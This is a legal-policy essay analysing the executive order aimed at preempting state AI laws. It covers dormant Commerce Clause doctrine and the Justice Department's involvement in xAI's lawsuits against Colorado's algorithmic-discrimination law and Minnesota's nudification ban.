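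California's insurance law resembled several state AI laws in requiring disclosure, and it regulated an industry that states have long supervised. Trump's order describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. At the signing, he argued that America must be unified because China is, with President Xi having the only vote there, according to WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. The law firm Manatt expects federal lawyers to argue that California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation, intrudes on national security and industrial policy. In *The Coming AI Preemption War*, Manatt calls such arguments neither frivolous nor close to settled.

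For most state AI laws, however, the comparison with *Garamendi* fails because Trump's order carries out no agreement with another country. Clinton had an agreement with Germany, and similar ones followed with Austria and France. Five years after *Garamendi*, the Supreme Court said in *Medellín* that the president's power to settle claims by executive agreement covered only "a narrow set of circumstances": civil disputes between Americans and foreign governments or nationals, which presidents had been settling for over 200 years.

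Souter also thought California had little at stake in insurance policies sold to Europeans in Europe at least 55 years earlier, and he distinguished its law from a general state law on securities. A state that regulates how software screens its own residents for jobs has a much stronger interest. Importance to national defense is not enough to override state law, since Truman lost even though his order stated that nearly all weapons contained steel and the country was at war.

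A judge might still stretch the precedent, as Breedon (2007) argues a lower court did in a case involving Chrysler. But the dissenters in *Garamendi*, who included the conservatives Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, wanted a stricter test than Souter's. According to a FindLaw commentary, they would have required an actual conflict between the state law and the terms of an executive agreement. The administration would have a serious case if it signed an agreement with Britain and Japan to share safety tests in confidence and a state then made developers publish them. Its case against a rule requiring a Utah shop to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot is weak.

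### A company on the day after the signing

Utah requires businesses, in some circumstances, to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI. On 12 December 2025, the day after Trump signed the order, a retailer using a chatbot to serve customers there still had to make the same disclosures, and the state could still penalize it for failing to. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's advice published the following week, warned companies not to treat the order as a safe harbor, meaning a legal protection for those who rely on it.

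A court could change that with an injunction ordering Utah's officials not to enforce the law. The ground could be federal preemption or something else, such as an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. Ropes & Gray explain that the retailer could itself sue the responsible official if it faced a credible threat of enforcement. It could also stop disclosing and argue preemption if the state tried to enforce the law, but it would risk a penalty if it lost. The Justice Department could sue too, as it has sued Texas and Iowa over immigration laws. If someone else won the injunction, the retailer would have to check whether the order covered it. A higher court could still lift any injunction.

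A federal statute would give the retailer more certainty. If it clearly overrode laws like Utah's, the retailer could drop the disclosures once the statute took effect. A federal regulation could have the same effect, but only if the agency had the authority to issue it. Utah could challenge that authority in court, and a cautious retailer would keep its disclosures until the courts ruled.

Many of the steps the order calls for would not change the retailer's duty. The Commerce Department could list Utah's law as onerous and the Task Force could file a complaint against it, but neither step would suspend the law. The FTC's policy statement would not suspend it either, because such a statement generally cannot preempt state law on its own, as Bullock (2025) notes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. If Utah agreed not to enforce its law in exchange for a federal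 grant, the retailer would face less risk during the grant period, but the law would remain in effect and Utah could start enforcing it again afterward.

### What lawyers concluded

Lawyers who disagree about whether states should regulate AI largely agree on these limits. Bullock wrote that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI*, another law firm's analysis, likewise concludes that only Congress can preempt them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, objects to the whole strategy. It argues that the Constitution leaves it to Congress to decide when the country needs a uniform rule, and to courts to judge state laws one at a time, so a coordinated campaign by the executive branch bypasses both.

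Some conservatives had similar doubts. Jipping and Malcolm wrote in *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* that a national AI policy should respect federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. They hoped the bill that the order calls for would clarify where federal policy should prevail. Lawrence Spiwak strongly supports preemption and complains that state AI laws raise costs across the economy. Yet in *Can the FCC Preempt State AI Laws*, he describes the legal options available without a clear statement from Congress as "shaky at best".

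Industry supporters defended the order mainly as a stopgap. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that it gives builders room to innovate "while Congress finishes the job", according to KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. How much room companies get depends on whether states hold back and whether the Justice Department wins in court.

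## The argument from interstate commerce

The first ground for suit in Trump's order is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. This argument rests on the Constitution, so the Task Force's lawyers don't need a federal statute to make it.

Courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against that commerce or unduly burden it, even when Congress has not acted. The Constitution doesn't expressly state this limit, which is called the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine stems from trade disputes between the states before the Constitution, when Rhode Island taxed imported New England rum, Connecticut levied duties on goods from other states, and Virginia taxed arriving ships.

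### The three tests

A state law is most vulnerable to this argument if it favors local businesses over out-of-state competitors. In 1935 the Supreme Court barred New York from excluding milk that dealers had bought from out-of-state farmers for less than New York's minimum price. As Bullock points out, an AI law that put heavy obligations on out-of-state developers and exempted local ones would probably fail too. But legislatures rarely write such laws. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) concede this in *The Evidence Gap*, although they work for Andreessen Horowitz, which lobbied for preemption.

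Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats everyone alike and affects interstate commerce only incidentally is still invalid if its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona order requiring growers to pack their Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, which would have forced one company to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need. Challengers seldom win under this test. Some of their best cases have involved transport, such as a challenge to a 1950s Illinois rule that required an unusual mudguard on trucks. Changing mudguards at the state line would have taken two to four hours.

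The third test, a bar on regulating conduct outside the state, is the most disputed. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down a California requirement that applied directly to sales in other states, where sellers had to pay artists a royalty on resold works. Some older Supreme Court opinions also condemned laws whose "practical effect" was to control commerce outside the state. If judges took those words literally, few laws in a large state would be safe.

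### The pork case

The Supreme Court considered both the balancing test and the bar on outside regulation in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The case concerned Proposition 12, which about 63 percent of California's voters approved in November 2018. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from the offspring of those pigs. California imports almost all its pork, so producers elsewhere would bear most of the initial cost.

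Two farm organizations sued. They estimated that complying would add more than $13, or 9.2 percent, to the cost of producing a pig and require $290 million to $348 million in new capital. The Biden administration and 26 states, including Texas and Ohio, supported them.

The producers conceded that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce in other states. All nine justices rejected this argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that the older cases had concerned price laws designed to protect local sellers. He added that many ordinary state laws influence people elsewhere, such as income taxes that lead companies to move.

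Gorsuch left some limits in place. In a footnote, he distinguished a 1982 case about an Illinois corporate takeover law that directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. Proposition 12, by contrast, covered only meat that companies chose to sell in California.

The producers also argued that the law failed the *Pike* test. The justices disagreed about whether the complaint plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and about whether a court could weigh that burden against the moral and health benefits that Californians wanted.

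| Justices | Substantial burden alleged? | Could a court weigh it against the benefits? | Outcome they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the suit |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss the suit |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Dismiss the suit |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back to the lower court |

Five justices saw a substantial burden and six thought courts could do the weighing, but only four held both views, so the producers lost.

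Gorsuch, borrowing a line from Antonin Scalia, compared the weighing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that judges often compare unlike things, such as free speech and clean streets.

Gorsuch addressed the size of the burden by stressing that producers had choices. They could give all their pigs more room, keep the pork for California separate, or stop selling there. They could also pass some of the cost on to Californians, who had voted for the law. Only four justices joined this passage, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who disagreed with it, regarded it as controlling.

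Roberts doubted that the choices were real. A processor sends different cuts of one pig to different states, so farmers who did not want to sell in California might have to follow its rules anyway. Kavanaugh added that a better complaint could succeed, perhaps under other parts of the Constitution. He mentioned the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires states to respect one another's laws, because Ohio expressly allowed farming methods that Proposition 12 penalized. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) likewise looks beyond the Commerce Clause for limits on state AI laws.

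### Why AI might be different

A developer typically trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a state that regulates how companies build models may in effect regulate them for the whole country. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) build a constitutional argument on this by going through the choices that pork producers had and arguing that AI developers don't have them.

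A pork producer could stop selling in California. But an AI developer could train its model in Washington State, sign no contract in New York, and still come under New York's law because another company built a New York service on the model. Even if the developer banned use in New York, users could easily get around the ban. The developer of an open model, which anyone may download and modify, has no control over where people use it.

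A pork producer could also separate its Californian meat from the rest, but a safety plan describes the model as a whole. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a developer who published a plan about the risks in only one state would probably violate the law. A developer also can't easily pass on the cost of a free chatbot, because there is no price to raise. Perault and Ramaswamy accept that a judge might treat giving the product away as a business choice that the Constitution does not protect, but they warn that one state's law could then end free access for all Americans.

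Some proponents of this argument would have states police harmful uses of AI, such as fraud and discrimination, and leave regulation of model development to Congress. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy Not the States* similarly argues that AI involves interstate commerce much more than the technologies of the agrarian and industrial ages did.

The pork producers also said that their product was hard to divide by state, and they still lost. The comparison with pork is fairly close for a company that runs a model on its own computers, because it can refuse users in a particular state, which is known as geofencing. *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter for the American Innovators Network, a start-up lobby, advises that a *Pike* claim is relatively unlikely to succeed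 where geofencing is possible. Open models are a better case for Perault and Ramaswamy, because the developers of those models cannot leave a state's market.

### The reply

The Harvard Law Review essay counters that differences between state laws are not a constitutional injury. A company that sells nationwide must expect to follow each state's rules, and under *Ross* the cost of compliance is not enough to invalidate them. A challenger would need concrete evidence that compliance is infeasible, that the burden is clearly excessive, or that the law protects local firms.

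The essay traces the opposite intuition to the early internet. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal court struck down a New York law on sexual material online, largely because publishers could not tell which users were in New York. Many companies can now locate their users and switch features on or off by state. The essay also cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornographic websites and noted how much the internet had changed. *Paxton* was a free-speech case, so it supports the essay's argument only indirectly.

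The essay's point about tailoring applies better to a chatbot's features than to its training. A company can turn off a feature in Texas, but training a separate model for the state would be expensive. Still, a uniform product can make compliance cheaper. If one safety plan covers the whole model, the developer can publish the same plan for every state, unless two states make incompatible demands.

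The size of a state's market is also a poor reason to strike down its law. In *Ross*, Gorsuch noted that if California's law were invalid because companies could not afford to leave the state's market, voters in small states would have more power to regulate than voters in large ones. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

A challenger must also address a law's benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that safety plans and audits make anyone safer, since a malicious developer could complete the paperwork and still offer a harmful product. Bullock considers this a policy judgment that courts will probably leave to New York's legislature. He also points out that *Pike* did not involve a safety law, and that the Court had long accepted local safety regulation.

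In their later article, Ramaswamy and Perault admit that judges rarely have the data to compare a law's costs and benefits properly. They ask whether $2 of costs for every $1 of benefits would be "clearly excessive" or whether it would take $3 or $4. They want the White House office that reviews federal regulations to also study the costs and benefits of state AI laws. Without such evidence, the uncertainty favors the states, because the challenger must show that the burden is excessive.

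### A safety plan and a hiring tool

One state might require developers of large models to publish a safety plan if they offer the model to its residents. Another might require local employers who screen job applicants with software to tell applicants they use it and to check it for bias.

| Question | Publishing a safety plan | Using a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law favor local firms? | No, if local developers have the same duty | No, if it covers all employers in the state |
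| Does it regulate conduct elsewhere? | Often, since staff may test the model and write the plan in another state | Very little, since the employer and the job are in the state |
| Can a company avoid it? | By blocking local users, but hardly at all if the model is open | By choosing another tool or screening by hand |
| Who bears the cost? | Developers, many of them in other states | Mostly local employers |

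The safety-plan law is more vulnerable to this argument, mainly because it governs work that developers may do outside the state. Arnold & Porter advise that states have a relatively strong legal position when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within their borders. They think a law would be more vulnerable if, for example, North Dakota tried to regulate how companies anywhere develop AI.

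Even so, the safety-plan law would probably survive. It applies to developers who choose to offer a model in the state, much as Proposition 12 applied to companies that chose to sell pork in California. The added cost may also be small. Bullock says developers of the most capable models already write and publish the kind of safety protocols that California's SB 53 requires. California has a further advantage because much of the burden falls on its own companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

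A law would be more vulnerable to challenge if it covered developers who had never dealt with the state, or if it could stop them from releasing a model. Perault and Ramaswamy object on both grounds to the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025. If that version kept a developer in Washington State from releasing an open model, people in the other 49 states would lose access too, which is a much greater burden than having to write a document.

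The hiring law would lose some of its protection if the state extended it to the companies that make the software, as Colorado did in its 2024 law. A vendor might then have to change its testing in another state to comply with Colorado's law. But the vendor could still decline to sell in Colorado, so its position is closer to a pork producer's than to an open-model developer's.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

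The most useful recent win for challengers is *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025). In that case the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld a preliminary injunction against a Minnesota law banning excessive price increases on generic drugs that reached the state's consumers. Minnesota admitted that it could penalize a Colorado manufacturer for a sale to a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later ended up in Minnesota. The court held that a state may not control the price of a sale that takes place entirely outside its borders, even if the law treats local and outside companies alike. It refused to rehear the case that August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025).

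An open-model developer could point out that its model also reaches a state through other companies. But the Eighth Circuit relied on precedents about price controls, and a requirement to publish a safety plan does not control prices. Arnold & Porter says it is uncertain whether a similar challenge would succeed against a law without price controls.

Courts also disagree about drug-price laws. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul* (2025), a federal district court in Illinois refused to block that state's law. The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* explains that the judge thought the drug makers were unlikely to show that Illinois was regulating beyond its borders. The drug makers appealed, and in July 2026 they were still asking for more time to file a brief, according to an order in the Seventh Circuit's *Association for Accessible Medicines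 v. Kwame Raoul* (2026).

Ropes & Gray note that courts have rejected challenges to state laws on online content, reasoning that a state can require changes within its borders even if the effects spread beyond them. In July 2026 a federal judge let NetChoice, a technology trade group, add a dormant Commerce Clause claim to its lawsuit over Maryland's design rules for websites that children use, but he did not decide whether the claim was sound. MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026) describes the group's argument that websites must either collect data on where users live or apply Maryland's rules beyond the state. If the court accepts this argument, sorting users by state will look more like a burden than an easy way to comply.

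In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, partly on interstate commerce grounds. On 27 April a judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026). The judge had not yet ruled on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction, and the order did not find that Colorado had burdened interstate commerce too heavily.

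### Congress can decide otherwise

The dormant Commerce Clause limits states only where Congress has not authorized them to act. If Congress passed a statute allowing states to require safety plans, developers could no longer challenge such requirements as a burden on interstate commerce, though they could still raise free-speech objections. Congress gave states similar permission to regulate insurance in 1945.

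Congress could impose a uniform rule. Between 2015 and 2019, House members introduced at least four bills that might have displaced state laws on farm products, including Proposition 12, but Congress passed none of them. In *Ross*, Gorsuch wondered whether the pork producers had come to court because persuading a few judges looked easier than persuading Congress. The Task Force's lawyers may face the same suspicion, since two attempts to pass an AI moratorium in Congress have failed.

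## The Justice Department in court: Colorado and Minnesota

In the year after Trump signed the order, the Justice Department took part in two lawsuits over state AI laws, both filed by Elon Musk's company xAI. In April 2026 the department asked to join xAI's suit against Colorado, and in August it gave the court its views in xAI's suit against Minnesota. As of early December 2026, the department was not known to have filed its own suit against a state AI law.

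### The Task Force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force on 9 January 2026 in a short memo to all Justice Department employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). She or a designee would chair it, with the associate attorney general, the department's third-ranking official, as vice chair. The other members were to come from the department's senior offices, the Civil Division, and the solicitor general's office, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. Bondi could add others later. The memo mostly quotes Trump's order and names no state law to challenge.

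In a memo of 13 October, Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, decided to fold the unit into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*. In September Trump had told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents. The new body's main job is criminal enforcement against foreign states, gangs and companies that use AI for fraud. Stanciuc describes the older unit as one that sues states over their AI laws, but this describes the work it was assigned rather than the work it did.

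On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. The announcement doesn't mention challenges to state laws. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the new task force, encouraged companies to monitor their systems and "welcome independent testing". Colorado had tried to require similar practices through risk-management programs and impact assessments.

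### Suing, intervening and advising

News reports often describe the department as "joining" or "backing" a case, which can refer to filings with very different consequences.

| Filing | The department's role | What it can do | Use against state AI laws by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suit | Plaintiff | Choose the court and the claims, seek an injunction, appeal | None has come to light |
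| Intervention | Party to a suit that someone else started | Add its own claims, seek an injunction, appeal | Colorado, 24 April |
| Statement of interest | Not a party | Offer the judge its view, which the judge may ignore | Minnesota, 18 August |

The department is willing to sue states over other matters. On the day it released the compliance guidance, it filed its second suit against Illinois over in-state tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. It has had since January to prepare a similar complaint about AI. It most likely delayed because its best arguments are weak without a federal AI statute, though it may also have preferred to let companies sue first.

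The department has also sided with an AI company by defending a state's decision rather than challenging a state AI law. In June it sought to intervene in a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil-rights organization, over gas turbines that power an xAI data center in Mississippi. The NAACP was suing under the federal Clean Air Act, and the department asked the court to dismiss the case. Daly and Condon (2026) reported in *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* that the department argued permits were Mississippi's responsibility and the state had decided none was required.

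### What Colorado required

Colorado enacted SB 24-205 in May 2024. The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and education. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a system that does not use race or sex still produces worse results for one group.

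*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Jenner & Block, lists the duties in the Colorado law. A developer had to disclose how it trained a system and any risks of discrimination that might arise from its intended uses. A deployer had to run a risk-management program, assess the system's impact and notify people when the system was involved in an important decision about them. If a bank used software to help decide who got a mortgage, for example, the software company would have had to describe the product's risks, and the bank would have had to assess them and tell applicants about the software.

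No company ever had to comply with the law, which was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators could not agree on how to amend it and in August 2025 postponed it to 30 June 2026. Two of the state's most senior Democrats, Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, had doubts about the law. They warned that a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation poses significant challenges" to the technology sector, a complaint close to Trump's own. Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, became the defendant when xAI sued.

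### xAI's four claims

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in Colorado's federal district court on 9 April 2026. It asked for an injunction on four grounds.

Its first claim was that the law violated the First Amendment. Cooper and colleagues summarize three complaints: that the law compelled companies to speak, that it discriminated by content and viewpoint, and that it burdened users' speech. The first is the easiest to assess. Courts usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, and a description of training data might qualify. A developer's prediction of how its product could discriminate is more like an opinion, so Colorado would have had more trouble defending that requirement.

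xAI's second claim, under the dormant Commerce Clause, was that Colorado was regulating companies outside the state and burdening interstate commerce. As with the hiring-tool law discussed above, the state's best answer was that it was regulating decisions about people in Colorado.

xAI also called key provisions unconstitutionally vague. A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. "Reasonable care" is a familiar standard from accident law, where judges and juries have applied it to drivers and doctors for generations. But nobody had yet established what it meant for the developer of an AI model. Weiser was preparing rules that could have answered some of these questions, so a judge had a good reason to wait for them.

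The last claim, under the Equal Protection Clause, is the one the Justice Department took up.

### The equal-protection argument

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Courts allow a state to classify people by race only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means. They are also skeptical of classification by sex, though somewhat less so.

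*Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) announced on 24 April that the Department of Justice had moved to intervene. The department filed its own complaint, with two arguments.

The department's first argument was that SB 24-205 compelled discrimination. Suppose software scores applicants for a warehouse job and passes half the men but only 30 percent of the women. The developer could be liable for the difference even though it never gave the software data on anyone's sex. To reduce its risk, the developer must compare results by sex and adjust the software until the gap narrows. In the department's view, this treats applicants differently because of their sex, and the state is responsible because its law made the developer do it.

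Second, the department argued that Colorado's law authorized companies to discriminate intentionally if the state approved of their purpose. The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

These arguments have some support in Supreme Court decisions. In 2009 the Court ruled for white firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, after the city discarded the results of a promotion exam because of racial disparities in the scores. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact laws were compatible with equal protection. In 2023 the Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The administration's objection extends well beyond AI.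 In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to reduce their enforcement of disparate-impact rules generally.

The Justice Department may have chosen this argument partly because it offered a way to join xAI's suit against Colorado. A 1964 civil-rights statute lets the attorney general intervene in a suit that alleges a denial of equal protection based on race, sex or similar traits, if he certifies that the case is of general public importance. The government can then seek the same relief as if it had brought the case. It is much less clear that the department could have sued Colorado over equal protection on its own, because the right belongs to individuals and Congress has not given the government a general power to enforce it for them.

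Cooper and colleagues point out that the department's complaint doesn't mention the law's effects on interstate commerce, the argument that Trump's order lists first. They also note that the department's press release doesn't mention the Task Force. One of the two officials quoted in the release, Harmeet Dhillon, runs the Civil Rights Division, which Bondi's memo had not listed among the Task Force's members. It is therefore uncertain whether the Task Force produced the filing, though the filing fits its assignment.

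### The best reply

Colorado could have answered that a developer can reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race or sex. Suppose the warehouse software gives extra points for an unbroken employment history, and women more often have gaps because they took time off to raise children. Adding ten points to every woman's score would be discrimination by sex. The developer could instead check whether gaps predict poor performance and, if they don't, drop that factor for everyone. This would treat all applicants alike, and it might also make the software better at picking good workers.

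The law required reasonable care, a weaker duty than producing equal results. A developer that tested its software, removed factors without predictive value and documented the rest would have had a good argument that it had complied, even if its results remained unequal. Because xAI and the department challenged the law before anyone had enforced it, they generally had to show that it was invalid in all its applications. Showing that some developers might respond with quotas would probably not have been enough.

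Federal law contains a similar duty. Employers have been liable for unjustified disparate impact since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, and Congress wrote the rule into statute in 1991. In 2015 the Court voted five to four to allow disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that such liability could raise serious constitutional questions if it led to quotas, but he thought limits on the claims and race-neutral remedies could prevent this. If every duty to avoid disparate impact were unconstitutional, these federal laws would be at risk too.

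The department could respond that dropping a factor because women score badly on it is still a decision based on sex. This is the central question, and the Supreme Court has not settled it. In 2024 the Court declined to review a ruling that let a Virginia high school use race-neutral admissions rules, which the school board had adopted partly to make the student body more diverse. Two justices dissented. A court that adopted the department's view would have to explain why a state can't ask companies to look for accidental bias and remove it by neutral means.

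The department also claimed, in the words of another official, Brett Shumate, that Colorado's law would "force AI models to produce false results". This assumes that the models' original results were true. Software trained on a company's past hiring decisions may have learned the prejudices of the managers who made them, in which case correcting it would make its results more accurate. In other cases, a difference in results between groups may reflect a real difference, such as in the risk of defaulting on a loan. Nobody can tell which is the case from the size of the difference.

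The diversity exemption was harder for Colorado to defend. The state could have argued that advertising a job more widely takes nothing from anyone, and that federal and state bans on job discrimination would still have applied to exempted practices. But the exemption made the legality of an AI system under SB 24-205 depend on whether it served diversity, and after the Harvard decision a court might well have rejected that distinction. It could then have struck out the exemption and left the rest of the law standing, which would have been a small victory for xAI.

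### Colorado replaces the law

No court had to decide any of this. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the judge had ruled on a motion for a preliminary injunction, and xAI agreed to delay that motion until Weiser had finished writing his rules. The judge's 27 April order halting enforcement is therefore weak evidence of who would have won.

In May 2026, less than a month later, the legislature replaced the law with SB 26-189, which the House passed by 57 votes to 6. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It still covers automated systems that help make important decisions about people, but it drops the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the mandatory risk-management programs and impact assessments.

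The remaining provisions mostly concern information and appeals. Developers must give documentation to the companies that use their systems. Those companies must tell people when they use such a system for an important decision, and must explain unfavorable decisions. People can correct wrong data and request a human review of the outcome. A rejected mortgage applicant in Colorado will have a better chance of finding out why, but under this law the bank will no longer have to look for patterns across all its applicants. That is a loss, because no one can tell from one rejection letter that software rejects a whole group too often. Older bans on discrimination in lending, housing and employment still apply.

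Colorado's replacement of SB 24-205 with SB 26-189 left xAI and the department with complaints about a law that would never take effect. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so neither can get a ruling on SB 24-205 unless part of the original dispute remains. They would need new arguments to challenge SB 26-189. The new law no longer contains what the equal-protection claim mainly challenged, though xAI could still object to the new disclosures on First Amendment grounds.

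The department's theory could also apply to Illinois, which since January 2026 has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against workers in protected groups. Illinois would be an obvious place to test the theory if the department believed it could win, but the administration kept returning to Colorado. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though the state had already repealed it.

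### What caused the rewrite

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Justice Department helped end the law. The department moved to intervene on 24 April, and the law was gone within weeks. SB 24-205 was also the only state law Trump singled out in his order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Five days after the department's motion, Cooper and colleagues predicted that the suit might spur new efforts to amend the law or delay it again.

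However, Colorado was already trying to change the law, and had postponed it in August 2025, more than three months before Trump signed the order. In March 2026, before xAI sued, a working group that Polis had convened proposed replacing the law with one based on notice and transparency. SB 26-189 follows the same approach. Legislators also faced a deadline they had set themselves, because the old law would have taken effect on 30 June and their regular session ended in May.

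Industry pressure probably mattered more than the federal filing. Technology companies and other businesses had objected to the law since 2024, and their objections were influential because the governor and the attorney general partly agreed with them. It is also hard to see the rewrite as a surrender to Trump, because Democrats control the Colorado House and the bill passed there 57 to 6, with support from most members of both parties.

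The lawsuit may still have had a small effect on the outcome. It gave opponents of the old law a concrete threat to cite, and it made another delay less attractive, since the state would have had to keep defending a law that its own leaders disliked. It may also have weakened the position of legislators who wanted to keep some duty to prevent discrimination. But if xAI and the department had not gone to court, Colorado would most likely have passed a similar law in the same session. The case is therefore poor evidence that federal pressure can make a state drop a law it wants to keep.

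### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota, by contrast, wanted to keep its law. HF 1606, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bans "nudification". Website operators and software makers may not let users turn a photo of a real person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original did not show. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) described it as the first such law in the country. Minnesota's law applies to the company that supplies the tool, whereas laws on fake nudes often punish the person who makes or shares the image.

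The penalties can reach $500,000 per violation. xAI says a company can be liable without knowing about the image or intending anyone to make it, a standard known as strict liability. A company that blocked almost every attempt could still owe a large sum for the few that succeeded.

xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July. Its complaint relies on the First Amendment and, unlike the one in Colorado, doesn't include a commerce claim. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on a site that tracks such cases, xAI argues that the law restricts speech based on its content and is overbroad. A court can strike down an overbroad law if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech, even when many of its applications are legitimate. That matters here because few people would defend a right to make fake nudes of a classmate.

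xAI maintains that it already forbids users to make such images and that its Grok Imagine tool has "rigorous protections" against them. It has even sued users who it alleges got around its safeguards. This helps its public case but cuts both ways in court. If the safeguards work, the law should cost xAI little. If they often fail, xAI has more to fear from the penalties, but Minnesota also has a better reason for the law.

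The Justice Department filed its statement of interest on 18 August, a day before the hearing. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the department took no position on whether the judge should block Minnesota's law. The department argued that the law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Neither point shows that the law is invalid, since a stricter state law doesn't necessarily conflict with a federal one, and slowing an industry is not unconstitutional in itself.

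### The promise on child safety

At the signing, Sacks promised that the administration would protect children's safety. Minnesota says it passed HF 1606 to combat a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material generated by tools such as Grok Imagine. It is hard to see why the department filed anything in this case if the administration meant to leave state child-safety laws alone.

The filing doesn't violate the order, because the child-safety exemption in section 8 covers only the proposed bill. The administration could also argue that HF 1606 isn't a child-safety law, since it also protects adults. The department did not ask the judge to block the law, perhaps because opposing a ban on fake nudes would have been unpopular.

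These are fair points, but they do little to help a state that relied on what Sacks said. HF 1606 protects both children and adults, and a ruling against it would remove the protection for both. Congress could let Minnesota write a narrower law only for minors, but the company would then need to know the age of the person in each photograph, which is often hard to tell. The Minnesota filing supports Casey Mock's warning that the exemption covers little.

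### The rulings

xAI lost the first two rounds because it had waited too long. It asked for an emergency order on 29 July, nearly three months after the governor had signed the law and three days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused two days later, writing that the delay suggested "that harm is not immediate".

On 4 September he also denied a preliminary injunction. He again cited the delay and found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, so the ruling left the main question open. It also did not support the department's warning about the effect of state rules on the industry.

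xAI appealed the same day and had more success. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). This is the most significant court order against a state AI law since Trump signed his own order, because Minnesota, unlike Colorado, was actively defending its law. It is temporary, however, and doesn't settle whether the ban is constitutional. Nor is there much reason to credit the Justice Department, which had not asked for an injunction. xAI won the order with a free-speech claim that it could have brought if Trump had never created the Task Force.

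## The list of onerous laws and the broadband money

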